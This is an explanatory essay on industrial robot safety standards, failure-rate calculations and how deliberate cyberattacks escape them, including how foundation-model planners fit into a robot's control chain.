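# Robot safety standards, deliberate attack, and what robots driven by foundation models need

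## Robot safety functions, failures and attacks

Robot safety engineering tries to keep robots from injuring the people around them. For most of its history, it dealt with parts that wear out and mistakes people make when they design, program or use a robot. Robot security deals with people who interfere with the machine on purpose. *Security Informed Safety*, by Netkachova and Bloomfield, describes safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment. The two fields grew up with separate standards and specialists, a division that made more sense when robots stood alone behind fences than it does now that factories connect them to networks, remove the fences and, in some cases, let AI models plan what the robots do next.

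The standard case is the industrial robot, a jointed arm that its owner can reprogram for different jobs. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for US workplace inspectors, divides the system into four parts: the arm; the tool at its end, such as a gripper; the controller, which holds the computers and power supply; and the teach pendant, a handheld unit that a worker uses to program the arm or steer it manually.

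One of these arms might work in a packing cell, taking jars from a conveyor and setting them into cartons on a table. A worker at the same table folds the cartons and checks the labels, so no fence separates the worker from the arm, and a laser scanner monitors the floor around them. At first the arm runs a fixed program, putting the same jars in the same places in the same order all day. Later the company wants to pack mixed orders, so it adds a camera and hands the planning to a model that can interpret pictures and text.

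### From command to movement

Suppose the fixed program reaches the line that fetches the next jar. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues traced how a controller made by ABB turns such a line into motion, and found the same basic architecture in the other leading makers' controllers. The main computer reads the line, plans a path for the gripper and calculates the joint angles needed to follow it. The axis computer compares each joint's actual position with its intended one and works out the signal for each motor. A drive unit supplies the motors with power, and a contactor, a heavy electrical switch, turns them on or off. Sensors report the new joint positions, and the comparison starts again.

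A software bug or a broken part anywhere along this chain could send the arm into the worker. According to *Industrial robots* (2015), guidance from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), makers do not normally build the chain to be reliable enough for such a risk. The guidance therefore calls for a two-channel protection system that is independent of the task program and takes priority over it. This system, the safety controller, sits beside the chain. In the layout DGUV describes, two processors compare their data with each other and act on a shut-down device, such as the contactor, to cut the power at the end of the chain.

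In the ABB controller, this part was a board made mostly of relays and simple circuits, and the user could not program it. The emergency stop button on the pendant was wired directly to the board. Mobile robots use a similar arrangement. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a factory transport robot whose laser scanners feed a dedicated safety computer, which cuts the power to the wheels when something comes too close.

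So the safety controller can override any movement the main computer commands, but only by slowing or stopping it. It cannot make the arm move differently. For example, when an arm made by the Danish company Universal Robots presses too hard against something, it stops and then backs off a little. According to the company's *Safety Functions Table*, the ordinary controller performs the backing-off, so the safety rating covers the stop but not the release, which could matter to a worker whose hand is trapped.

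The separation between the two controllers has also become less physical. DGUV welcomed the move from relays to microprocessors because limit switches no longer wear out, faults are easier to diagnose and reactions can be faster. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2022) describes a common design in which two separate devices, each with its own data, clock and power paths, check the main processor. It also describes a trend towards putting safety functions and ordinary computing on shared chips with internal barriers. These changes are sensible if the concern is wear, but they raise concerns about tampering, because a program is easier to alter remotely than a relay. Quarta and colleagues warned that implementing safety in software raises the potential impact of a security flaw.

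### Safety functions and the safe state

A safety function is a task the control system performs to reduce a danger. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides it into detection, evaluation and reaction, all of which must work to protect a worker. In the packing cell, the scanner detects a person, the safety controller evaluates the signal, and the drives and contactor carry out the stop.

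Universal Robots lists twenty numbered safety functions for its arms. Five kinds cover most of what the packing cell needs.

| Safety function | What sets it off | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses the red button | Brakes under control, then loses motor power |
| Protective stop | A scanner, light curtain or door switch detects someone | Stops and holds still with the motors powered, while the safety controller monitors the standstill |
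| Speed limit | The tool or the elbow approaches a set speed | Slows down or stops |
| Limited working space | A joint or the tool approaches a set boundary | Slows down or stops before crossing it |
| Force limit | The arm approaches a set contact force | Holds its motor torque down, or stops |

An emergency stop depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button, so Universal Robots tells customers not to rely on it as routine protection. A protective stop needs no human decision. The arm can resume after one either automatically or when someone resets it, according to the company's *Safety FAQ*.

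The company that installs the arm chooses the limits in the last three rows. An outside signal can also switch a Universal Robots arm to a second, stricter set of limits within half a second. In the packing cell, the scanner would use this so that the arm works fast while the worker is away, slows as the worker approaches and stops if the worker comes closer still. The force limit is for contact that happens anyway. None of these limits is exact. The maker states a tolerance of 50 millimetres per second on tool speed and 25 newtons on force, so the installer has to leave a margin.

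Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a robot. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, leaving the mechanical brakes to stop the arm. A category 1 stop brakes with the motors and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on. DGUV points out that category 0 stops wear the brakes, which eventually makes the arm less safe. Category 1 stops spare the brakes but rely on drive electronics that are normally not fit for safety functions. A safety-rated timer is therefore usually added to cut the power after a fixed interval, whether or not the motors have braked properly.

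These safety functions rely on a safe state, the condition a machine goes to when something is wrong. Universal Robots defines it as a stop with the drive power removed. Epson's *Explanation of Robot Controller Safety Functions* says that if the arm exceeds its maximum speed or leaves its monitored area, the controller triggers an emergency stop and immediately removes torque from the motors. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because it stays where it is without power. Ding and colleagues study an exception, the walking robot, which falls over when it loses power.

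### Failure, mistake and attack

If the arm in the packing cell swings at full speed while the worker has both hands in a carton, the protective stop has failed. The cause could be wear, a mistake or a deliberate act, and the right defence depends on which it was.

Wear and chance produce random hardware failures. For example, a relay's contacts can weld together, which leaves the power on. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes the definition from the general functional safety standard IEC 61508, which says that such a failure occurs at a random time and results from the degradation of hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer with records of many relays can give a failure rate per hour. Designers protect against these failures by adding a second relay and checking both. This works because wear and chance do not respond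 to the defence, so adding a second relay does not make the first more likely to stick.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, the software, the installation or the way people use the machine. The mistake may stay hidden for years, but the function fails whenever certain conditions arise, until someone corrects the mistake. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor gave the signal to resume, and the arm struck the worker. Every component had worked as designed, so a second copy of the same sensor would not have helped. Lundteigen and Rausand make the general point that a mistake repeated in two redundant channels can make both fail together. The defence against systematic failures is careful design, review and testing.

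An attacker can choose when to strike and try something else if the first attempt fails. Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues (2019) note in *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* that an active and smart adversary behaves differently from a fault, so work on safety does not necessarily improve security. In a mailing-list exchange, *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, the safety consultant Peter Bishop (2015) wrote that the accidental causes in a safety analysis form a fairly static list with fairly constant likelihoods, whereas the list of possible attacks on the same system keeps growing and their likelihood varies and is hard to quantify. A robot that was well protected at delivery may therefore no longer be well protected five years later, even if nobody has changed it.

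Many attacks exploit an existing design mistake, such as a missing password check. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that if the conditions that trigger a hidden mistake arise at random, one can argue that the resulting failures are random too. That argument doesn't hold when an attacker creates the conditions deliberately.

*The Intertwining of Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2016) quotes Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, who disputed that attacks need separate treatment. He argued that where the permitted failure rate is low enough, natural failure and human malice are indistinguishable, because the worst thing an adversary could do could also happen naturally. A system correctly designed for safety would then already cover the attacks that matter for safety. He allowed one exception, coordinated attacks against independent components.

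The argument has some force, because a designer who has planned for every bad sensor reading has also planned for a forged one. But it has a very large exception. Two-channel protection assumes that both channels will not fail together, and the industrial security consultant Langner (2017) argues that an attacker would logically manipulate several components at once. In the packing cell, that might take little coordination. If both channels take their speed limit from the same settings, one change to those settings defeats both.

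### Robots that take their plans from a model

The fixed program in the packing cell is a list of movements that somebody wrote and tested. To pack mixed orders, the cell needs software that can detect what is on the table and choose the robot's movements. Such software usually consists of many programs running side by side, and the Robot Operating System (ROS) is the most popular way to connect them. Despite its name, ROS is a messaging layer, not an operating system. Zhu and colleagues describe each program as a node, which publishes messages on named topics and subscribes to the topics whose data it needs. For example, the camera node publishes pictures and the planning node receives them. In the first generation of ROS, a central program called the ROS master keeps a directory of what each node offers. ROS 2 has no master, and the nodes find each other.

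Foundation models are large neural networks trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that use these models, sorts the models by where they enter the control chain. A planning step turns the instruction *u* and the observations so far, *o*, into a plan, *p = G(u, o)*. A policy step turns the observations and the plan into an action, *a = Π(o, p)*. Ordinary control software then converts the action into motor commands, much as the ABB controller does.

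A large language model usually serves as the planner, *G*. It breaks an instruction such as "pack order 12, glass on top" into steps, but it works on text, so other software has to describe what is on the table. A vision-language model (VLM) does the same job but takes the camera pictures directly as input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) covers both *G* and *Π*, turning pictures and an instruction into movements.

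The packing cell uses a VLM planner that calls fixed skills, a small set of routines that engineers have written and tested for picking up an object, placing it in a carton and waiting. For each order, the model outputs a sequence of these routines with the details filled in, such as "pick up the blue jar, place it in carton 3". The model can choose the wrong jar or carton, but it cannot generate new movements. A person or a program can read the plan before the arm starts.

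A VLA may produce no such plan. It outputs a stream of small movements, each of which may look harmless by itself, and it can move the arm anywhere within reach. This freedom is useful because nobody has to write a routine for every new object, but it also means that a mistake or an attack can affect the motion itself as well as the choice of task.

Either kind of model can run on top of the same safety controller, with the same limits on speed, space and force, and those limits hold even if the model is wrong. But they cover only how the arm moves, not the task it is doing. If the planner has the arm put drain cleaner into a carton of baby food, slowly and inside the permitted space, no safety function in the table above reacts.

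Industry seems well aware that this is unsettled. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) finds that the literature consistently treats safety as a condition for deployment, particularly in workspaces that robots share with people. It calls for systems that stay safe when their inputs differ from anything in their training data, and it also reports the complaint from factories that over-cautious stops reduce production. In the packing cell, the same few settings have to meet both demands.

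## How safety standards calculate failure, and why an attack does not fit

The worker's safety depends on the arm's speed limit, whether a fixed program or a model plans the packing. No speed limit works every time, so the standards set a maximum for how often it may fail. They express this maximum as a PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure of a safety function per hour, and the manufacturer has to show by calculation that the design stays under it. The method works well for relays and sensors, but it doesn't readily account for a person who is trying to make the safety function fail.

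### From a hazard to a required level

The work begins with a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the steps. The designers first write down the machine's limits: what it is for, who will be near it, how far it reaches, how long it should last and how people might foreseeably misuse it. They then list the hazards using a checklist, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of an injury, and decide whether they can accept it. If they can't, they must first try to reduce the hazard by changing the machine, then add safeguards, and use warnings and training last. In the packing cell, they would consider a weaker arm first, then a laser scanner, then a sign on the wall.

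This first step leaves out deliberate harm. Kosmowski, Śliwiński and Piesik (2019), in *Integrated Functional Safety and Cybersecurity. Analysis Method for Smart Manufacturing Systems*, point out that the ISO 12100 process did not consider intentional abuse. The main robot standard, ISO 10218, now relies on that process more than it used to. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions and found that the new Part 1, which addresses robot manufacturers, drops its own list of points to assess and refers to ISO 12100 instead.

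If a safeguard relies on the control system, the designers next work out how reliable the safeguard has to be. They can use either ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by performance level (PL) from a to e, or IEC 62061, which grades them by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3.

ISO 13849-1 bases the required performance level (PL) on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it. In the packing cell, the arm at full speed could cause a permanent injury, and the worker stands beside it all day. The speed limit needs PL d if the worker has a fair chance of pulling back in time, and PL e if not. IEC 62061 uses points. Constant exposure might score 5, a possible hazardous event 3 and harm that can rarely be avoided 3, for a total of 11. That total requires SIL 2 if the injury would be a broken limb or a lost finger, and SIL 3 if it would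 be death or a lost arm. The precise-looking calculation that follows therefore rests on a few rough judgements, including how likely the hazardous event is.

Each level corresponds to a band of PFH. The last column below converts the bands into years of continuous running.

| PL | SIL | PFH, per hour | One dangerous failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
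| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

### The two robot classes

ISO 10218-1 directly sets the level for the robot's own safety functions. The 2011 edition required PL d or SIL 2 of every industrial robot. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes, and requires only PL b or SIL 1 for Class I but still PL d or SIL 2 for Class II. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the EU listed the 2025 edition as a harmonised standard under its Machinery Directive in September 2026.

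A robot belongs to Class I if it meets all three of these limits: its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less, it can press with no more than 50 newtons, and the centre point of its tool can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that 50 newtons is below the pain threshold of every body part tested in a University of Mainz study. The arm in the packing cell moves faster than 250 millimetres per second when the worker is away, so it is in Class II.

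An arm's class depends on what it could do without any safety functions. A fast arm does not qualify for Class I just because its speed limit is set to 250 mm/s. This rule also limits the harm from tampering, though the standard adopted it for other reasons. If an attacker switched off every safety function of a Class I arm, the arm would still be light, slow and weak. The tool can still make it dangerous, since 50 newtons behind a blade can do serious harm. The company that adds the tool has to assess the whole application, and Ferraro and colleagues warn that the application may need a higher performance level (PL) than the robot supplies. If a stop function consists of a robot part at PL b and a tool part at PL c, and their exact failure rates are unknown, the whole function can be rated PL b at most.

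### Two channels and what they share

A manufacturer needs failure rates for the parts to show that a design meets its level. Makers of switches and contactors test a batch and report the number of cycles after which 10% have failed dangerously. Lundteigen gives the example of a contactor for which this number is two million. If it switches once a minute for 16 hours a day, its dangerous failure rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 57 years. If it switches once a day, the rate is about a thousand times lower.

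If diagnostics detect a dangerous fault and the controller stops the machine, the calculation no longer counts that fault as dangerous. The rate of the remaining, undetected dangerous failures is λ. If a contactor's diagnostics catch 75% of dangerous faults, λ is a quarter of its original dangerous failure rate.

The other main tool is a second channel, a complete path from sensor to power switch that can carry out the safety function alone. ISO 13849-1 allows five layouts, called categories B, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Categories B, 1 and 2 have one channel, which is tested regularly in category 2. Categories 3 and 4 have two channels, so that no single fault disables the safety function, and category 4 requires better diagnostics than category 3.

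Some problems, such as heat in a shared cabinet or a bad batch of relays, can disable both channels, which limits the benefit of having two. Engineers call these common-cause failures and represent them with a factor β, the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other. They get β from handbooks, manufacturers or a checklist in the standard.

For two such channels, Lundteigen gives this formula:

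PFH ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

Here T is the interval after which someone inspects both channels and renews them as needed. The first term is the rate at which both channels fail independently. Each channel fails within T with a probability of roughly λT, so both fail with a probability of roughly (λT)². Dividing by T gives an hourly rate of λ²T, and the factor (1 − β)² excludes common-cause failures. The second term, βλ, is the rate of common-cause failures, each of which disables both channels.

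Suppose each channel of the packing cell's speed limit has an undetected dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, β is 0.02 and T is 87,600 hours (ten years). The first term is then 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the second is 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, for a total of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That total is within PL d, while one channel alone would reach only PL c.

The figure is slightly too high because the formula assumes that λT is no more than 0.1, and here it is 0.175. Without the approximation, the result is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. According to Ferraro and colleagues, ISO 10218-1:2025 introduced an alternative that lets a robot's safety function omit the second channel if it reaches PL d with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. Both figures also meet this alternative.

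Common causes account for a larger share of the PFH as the parts get better. If improved diagnostics caught 90% of the remaining failures in the example, λ would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the PFH to about 7 × 10⁻⁹. More than half of that PFH would come from the 2% of failures that the channels share, because the first term shrinks with the square of λ and the second only in proportion to λ.

These calculations do not cover systematic failures, which the standards handle through rules for the development work, without assigning a failure rate. Lundteigen suggests that a related problem, human error, is why IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3, because people interact with machines so much that SIL 4 would be very hard to achieve.

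### Adding an attacker to the sum

Suppose someone alters the settings from which both channels take their speed limit. In the formula, β rises from 0.02 to 1 for this kind of failure. The simplest way to include this failure is to add a third term for the rate of successful attacks.

One successful attack per 1,000 robot-years, or one a year among 1,000 robots, is a rate of 1 ÷ (1,000 × 8,760), or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is nearly three times the common-cause term and would be enough by itself to rule out PL e. The next table adds different attack rates to the example's 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

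| Successful attacks | Attack term, per hour | Total PFH | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| One per 1,000 robot-years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d |
| One per 100 robot-years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c |
| One per 10 robot-years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | PL a |

Better relays would not fix the results in the last two rows, because the total can't fall below the attack term however reliable the hardware is. The answer therefore depends mostly on the attack rate, and nobody has a good way of finding it.

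Even with plenty of data, an average failure rate can be misleading about attacks. Suppose 1,000 identical arms run for ten years. In one case, an attacker disables the speed limit on one arm each year. In another, nothing happens until the tenth year, when someone finds a flaw in the shared software and uses it on ten arms in one night. Both cases average one successful attack per 1,000 robot-years. But in the second, an owner who checked the records after nine years would have calculated a rate of zero, and scheduled maintenance would not have helped when the attack came. Independent wear hardly ever causes so many failures at once, but attackers could easily do so because they choose when to act and reuse methods that work.

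The standard methods assume a constant rate. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft ISO report on calculating PFH, lists constant-rate transitions among the limitations and leaves users to verify that the assumption fits their system. The assumption usually holds for a contactor within its rated life.

Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, argues that "probability" is the wrong word. He follows a hidden flaw through five levels. At the first, nobody knows about the flaw. At the second, someone has discovered it, and at the third, they also know which state of the system is dangerous but can't bring that state about. At all three levels, the flaw causes harm only as often as the dangerous conditions arise by themselves. At the fourth, somebody has a working exploit, and the chances of harm rise enormously although the machine has not changed. At the fifth, the exploit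 is already inside the machine, and harm depends on whether someone activates it. Ladkin doubts that engineers can estimate the probability that this person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. He would instead describe the risk by how far the flaw has progressed and how bad the result could be.

He also shows how an intruder can invalidate a safety analysis that was sound when the engineers wrote it. Suppose they expect an electrical protection device to malfunction once a year and design for that. An intruder who can reprogram the device can make it malfunction every day, even if the owner resets it each time, so the fault happens 365 times as often as the engineers assumed.

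Experience in service loses much of its value for the same reason. IEC 62061 gives some credit to devices proven in use. A report from the Finnish research centre VTT, *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security* (Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo, 2018), notes that a long history does not necessarily guarantee a secure system. A vulnerability may be very unlikely to cause trouble by chance, but the report calls that probability "meaningless" once somebody exploits the vulnerability on purpose.

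### Checksums against noise and against forgers

The speed limit is a stored setting, and the signal that a person has come close may reach the safety controller as a network message. Either can go wrong even when every relay works. Hartmann and colleagues describe new clauses in ISO 10218-1:2025 that cover both. Clause 5.3.5, on safety settings, includes ways to verify them, such as a checksum and an identifier. Clause 5.3.6, on communication, sorts networks into three categories taken from IEC 62280, a railway standard for safety-related messages. It also requires countermeasures against messages that are corrupted, late or masked, meaning that they pass for something else.

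A checksum is a short number calculated from the data by a fixed rule, such as adding up the digits. Under that rule, a speed limit of 250 is sent with the checksum 7. If interference turns the 250 into 650, the receiver calculates 11, which does not match, and rejects the message. Real checksums use better rules, and random garbage has about a one in four billion chance of passing a well-designed 32-bit one. An engineer can put that probability into a PFH calculation because noise produces a match only by chance.

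The checksum rule is public, so a forger who can replace the 250 with 650 can also replace the checksum of 7 with 11. The receiver then finds a perfect match, and the chance of the false message passing the check rises from one in four billion to certainty. A longer checksum would not help, but a cryptographic code that depends on a secret key as well as on the data would. Somebody without the key can't work out the matching code, so the protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret.

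A plain checksum protects stored settings a little more than this suggests. If the installer records the checksum somewhere other than on the robot, a technician can later compare it with the robot's current one and detect a careless or unskilled change. But this works only if the technician makes the comparison and the display shows the true value. Even then, with the simpler kinds of checksum, a skilled person can choose new settings that produce the old number.

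Engineers who write communication standards distinguish failures from attacks. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, says that the threats in IEC 62280 come from technical sources or the environment rather than from people, and that the standard's methods protect only partly against intentional attacks. Railways have therefore added measures such as separate networks. In its specification for OPC UA Safety, a way of sending safety messages between industrial machines, the OPC Foundation writes that the document "does not describe any measures which will lower the risk of malevolent attacks". The specification assumes that the underlying communication system is secure enough, leaves security out of its compliance tests and calls for a separate threat analysis of the finished application.

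Dividing the work this way is reasonable, since one document can hardly cover everything, but a buyer may take a certificate for safe communication as evidence of protection against forgery. A security standard does not automatically provide that protection either. Kosmowski and colleagues tabulate requirements from IEC 62443, the main series on industrial security, and in their table cryptographic protection of messages appears only at the upper two of four security levels.

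### Attempts to combine the two in one calculation

If nobody can supply an attack rate, one option is to leave it out of the calculation, as Kosmowski and colleagues do. They calculate the PFH as usual, then use the system's security to limit the PL or SIL that the manufacturer may claim. An assessor rates the system from 1 to 4 on each of the seven groups of requirements in IEC 62443, such as identifying users, protecting integrity and keeping data confidential. The weighted average of the ratings falls into one of four ranges. The maximum PL or SIL depends on that range and on how many faults the hardware tolerates.

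They tried it on a door lock that keeps workers away from moving rollers on a production line for tyre cord. The parts had a PFH of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, good enough for PL e. The seven security ratings were 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.43 with equal weights. That put the system in the second range, where two-channel hardware is limited to PL d. The lock needed only PL d, so it still passed, but without the margin it had when only the hardware was counted.

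The method has an advantage over the sum in the previous table, because good relays can't make up for poor security and nobody has to invent a rate. The scoring is harder to defend. The third range starts at 2.5, so with equal weights, raising the confidentiality rating from 2 to 3 would lift the average to 2.57 and allow a claim of PL e for the lock, although the paper says that confidentiality often plays a minor role in safety systems. A system with the lowest rating for identifying users and the top rating for everything else would average 3.57 and fall in the best range. Sensible weights would reduce both problems, but the result would then depend on the weights. The limits also rise when the hardware has a second channel, which is odd if the concern is an attacker who alters both channels.

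Other researchers include the attacker in the model. An attack-fault tree is a diagram of how component failures and attack steps could combine to make a system fail. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) treats the faults as random and the attack steps as choices by an attacker who wants a high probability of success at low cost. The method finds the best trade-offs between cost and probability, since there is usually no single best attack. This is much closer to how attackers behave than a constant rate is. However, the method still needs an estimate of the cost of every step, and a newly published flaw can suddenly change those costs.

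*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025), a study of connected vehicles, goes further towards a single number. It starts with one curve for the probability of a functional fault by a given time and another for the probability of a cyberattack. It then connects them with a copula, a function that links two probability distributions, so that each influences the other. The idea that faults and attacks can make each other more likely seems right. But the calculation needs the attack curve as an input, and whether attacks can be given such a probability is in dispute.

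The best reply to the sceptics is that they are asking for the wrong probability. Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World* proposes estimating the chance that a defence fails if someone attacks it, which requires no data on how often attacks happen. An expert could usefully compare two designs for the packing cell this way. But this estimate is not a rate per hour, so it can't go into the PFH. Repeated attempts are also not independent. If a defence stops 99 attackers and the hundredth finds a way through, the next attempt by the same method will probably succeed too.

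Braband objects to false precision. He examined a draft part of IEC 62443 that rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplied them and divided the product by 4, a value used as the tolerable risk without explanation. He points out that the ratings only put things in order, so multiplying them has no more meaning than multiplying the letters B and C. The draft failed its vote. His earlier paper, *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), called the approach unjustified, and also dangerous because users would no longer need to think about security qualitatively.

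The sceptics have the better case on the narrow question of PFH, because none of these methods produces an attack rate that a manufacturer could add to a contactor's failure rate and defend to an assessor. Even the Gdańsk group, which did the door-lock study, writes in a companion paper that safety and security analyses should not be integrated directly (Śliwiński, Kosmowski and Piesik, 2019).

Malm and colleagues recommend a more modest approach that a small company could follow. Safety and security specialists carry out separate assessments, and the security team passes on every finding that could affect a safety function. For the packing cell, the safety team would add "someone on the office network can change the speed limit" to its list of risks without assigning a probability. The safety team then also checks the remedy, since a security measure can block a safety function when the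 worker needs it.

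## What robot safety standards say about deliberate attack

Malm and colleagues' advice only works if the company carries out a security assessment. Whether the safety standards require one depends on small differences in wording, because in these documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. Until 2025, the robot standard, ISO 10218, did not mention security, and the general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, had only a few sentences on it.

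### IEC 61508 and malevolent action

Ladkin's *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* identifies four passages that mention security in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Clause 1.2 excludes requirements for security policies and services from the scope. Clause 7.4.2.3 requires designers to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they judge such action reasonably foreseeable, they should carry out a security threat analysis. If that analysis identifies threats, clause 7.5.2.2 recommends a vulnerability analysis to determine the security requirements. Notes to both clauses refer to IEC 62443 for guidance. Finally, an annex on software requires the supplier's safety manual to give details of security measures against listed threats only if the supplier has taken any.

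A designer can stop partway through this sequence. For example, an engineer who decided in 2010 that an attack on a packing cell was not foreseeable could skip the remaining steps. None of the four passages provides a test of what is foreseeable.

Ladkin argues that the clauses do not suffice. An intruder can make a known hazard more frequent, as with the reprogrammed protection device, but can also create a new hazard or stop a safety function from working. In the packing cell, the intruder might make the arm throw a jar or suppress the scanner's signal. Ladkin checks the clauses against weaknesses that Chatham House, a London research institute, found at nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room, some plants had undocumented internet connections, and some devices still had their factory passwords. In 1992, a maintenance contractor's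 infected computer had passed malware to a plant through a protected remote connection. Ladkin concludes that the clauses would not have eliminated any of these weaknesses, because IEC 61508 requires analyses and documentation but no specific action to improve security. However, the standard uses "should" for the analyses, which makes them a recommendation rather than a requirement.

He seems right that the clauses guarantee little. It would be unfair to expect a general standard to list every port and password, and IEC 61508 does refer to a far more detailed series. But it does so in a note, which doesn't require anyone to follow the series.

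IEC 61511, the corresponding standard for process plants, uses firmer wording. Its 2016 edition states that a security risk assessment "shall be carried out" and that the design must provide the necessary resilience against the risks identified. It also requires access protection wherever engineers can change the safety program or bypass a function. Ladkin still finds a gap, because the standard gives no guidance on who should have access. A plant might give access to its security guards, who watch each other when they patrol in pairs, but a guard can't necessarily see what a colleague is typing.

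The IEC committee has been working on a third edition of IEC 61508. An engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, who sits on the committees for both IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, discusses the work in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*. He was helping to rewrite the clause on safety communication in Part 2. Any stronger security clauses in the new edition would not automatically apply to robots, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the 2025 edition for robot manufacturers, cites only the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 2. A dated reference doesn't extend to later editions. Ladkin found no mention of security in that part of IEC 61508.

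### The cybersecurity clauses in ISO 10218

Hartmann and colleagues found that ISO 10218-1:2011 contained nothing on cybersecurity. According to its foreword, the 2025 edition adds cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The theft of a customer's order data would therefore be outside its scope unless it helped somebody cause an injury.

Clause 5.1.16 of Part 1 requires the manufacturer to carry out a cyber threat assessment. If the assessment shows that a threat may lead to a security risk, the manufacturer has to secure the communication interfaces, authenticate users and use encrypted protocols. Clause 7.5.11 requires the manual to describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and to state that organisational measures are also necessary.

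The main advance over IEC 61508 is that the assessment is compulsory, but its outcome still depends on the manufacturer's judgement. Two makers of the packing cell's arm could both carry out an assessment and reach different decisions. One might assume that only trusted technicians can reach the network port and leave it open, while the other might expect customers to connect the arm to an office network and therefore require a login.

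Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that combines the arm, gripper, scanner and conveyor into a working cell. The integrator often knows about connections that the arm's manufacturer could not have foreseen, such as the link to the camera and the model that plans the orders. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers cybersecurity in clause 5.2.16 and the matching user instructions in clause 7.5.23. Clause 5.2.16 takes up less than a page in a document of more than 200 pages. According to the Analog Devices engineer, the committee is preparing a further report, ISO/TR 20218-3, to expand on the limited information about cybersecurity. ISO's project page for that report, *Robotics — Safety design for industrial robot systems — Part 3*, still listed it as a draft in 2026.

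Some older kinds of safety rule may also help against intruders. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, explains that only one control station, local or remote, may be active at a time. In the packing cell, someone at a distant computer therefore shouldn't be able to move the arm while a technician is using the pendant. The rule prevents two people from giving conflicting commands by mistake. It stops an intruder only if the intruder can't alter the software that enforces it.

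The new clauses have little connection to the EU law that the standard was prepared for. A table in CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European version of Part 1, matches the standard's clauses to the requirements of the 2006 Machinery Directive. Clause 5.1.16 has no entry of its own and is covered only by entries that cite a whole chapter or subchapter.

### Masked messages

ISO 10218-1:2025 also defines a new term, "masked message". Hartmann and colleagues call it the standard's first term concerning data communication security and connect it with spoofing, in which an attacker sends a message under a false identity. Clause 5.3.6 requires countermeasures against masked messages, so if they were right, it would be a defence against forgery.

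The origin of the term suggests otherwise. The definition comes from IEC 61508-2:2010, which has no security clauses. Standards for safety communication use the related word "masquerade", which IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2010) lists as a communication error alongside corruption, loss and delay. *Functional Safety and Communications* (61508 Association, 2024) explains it as a standard message that mimics a fail-safe one. For example, the packing cell's scanner and label printer might share a network. A faulty network switch could then garble a message from the printer so that the safety controller mistakes it for the scanner's signal that the area is clear, creating a danger that nobody intended.

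The usual countermeasures are also designed to catch errors. OPC Foundation's *Safety measures* lists three measures against masquerade: a running message number, a set of identifiers for the sender and a data integrity check. A printer is very unlikely to get all three right by accident, but a forger who knows the protocol could supply them, just as they could supply a plain checksum.

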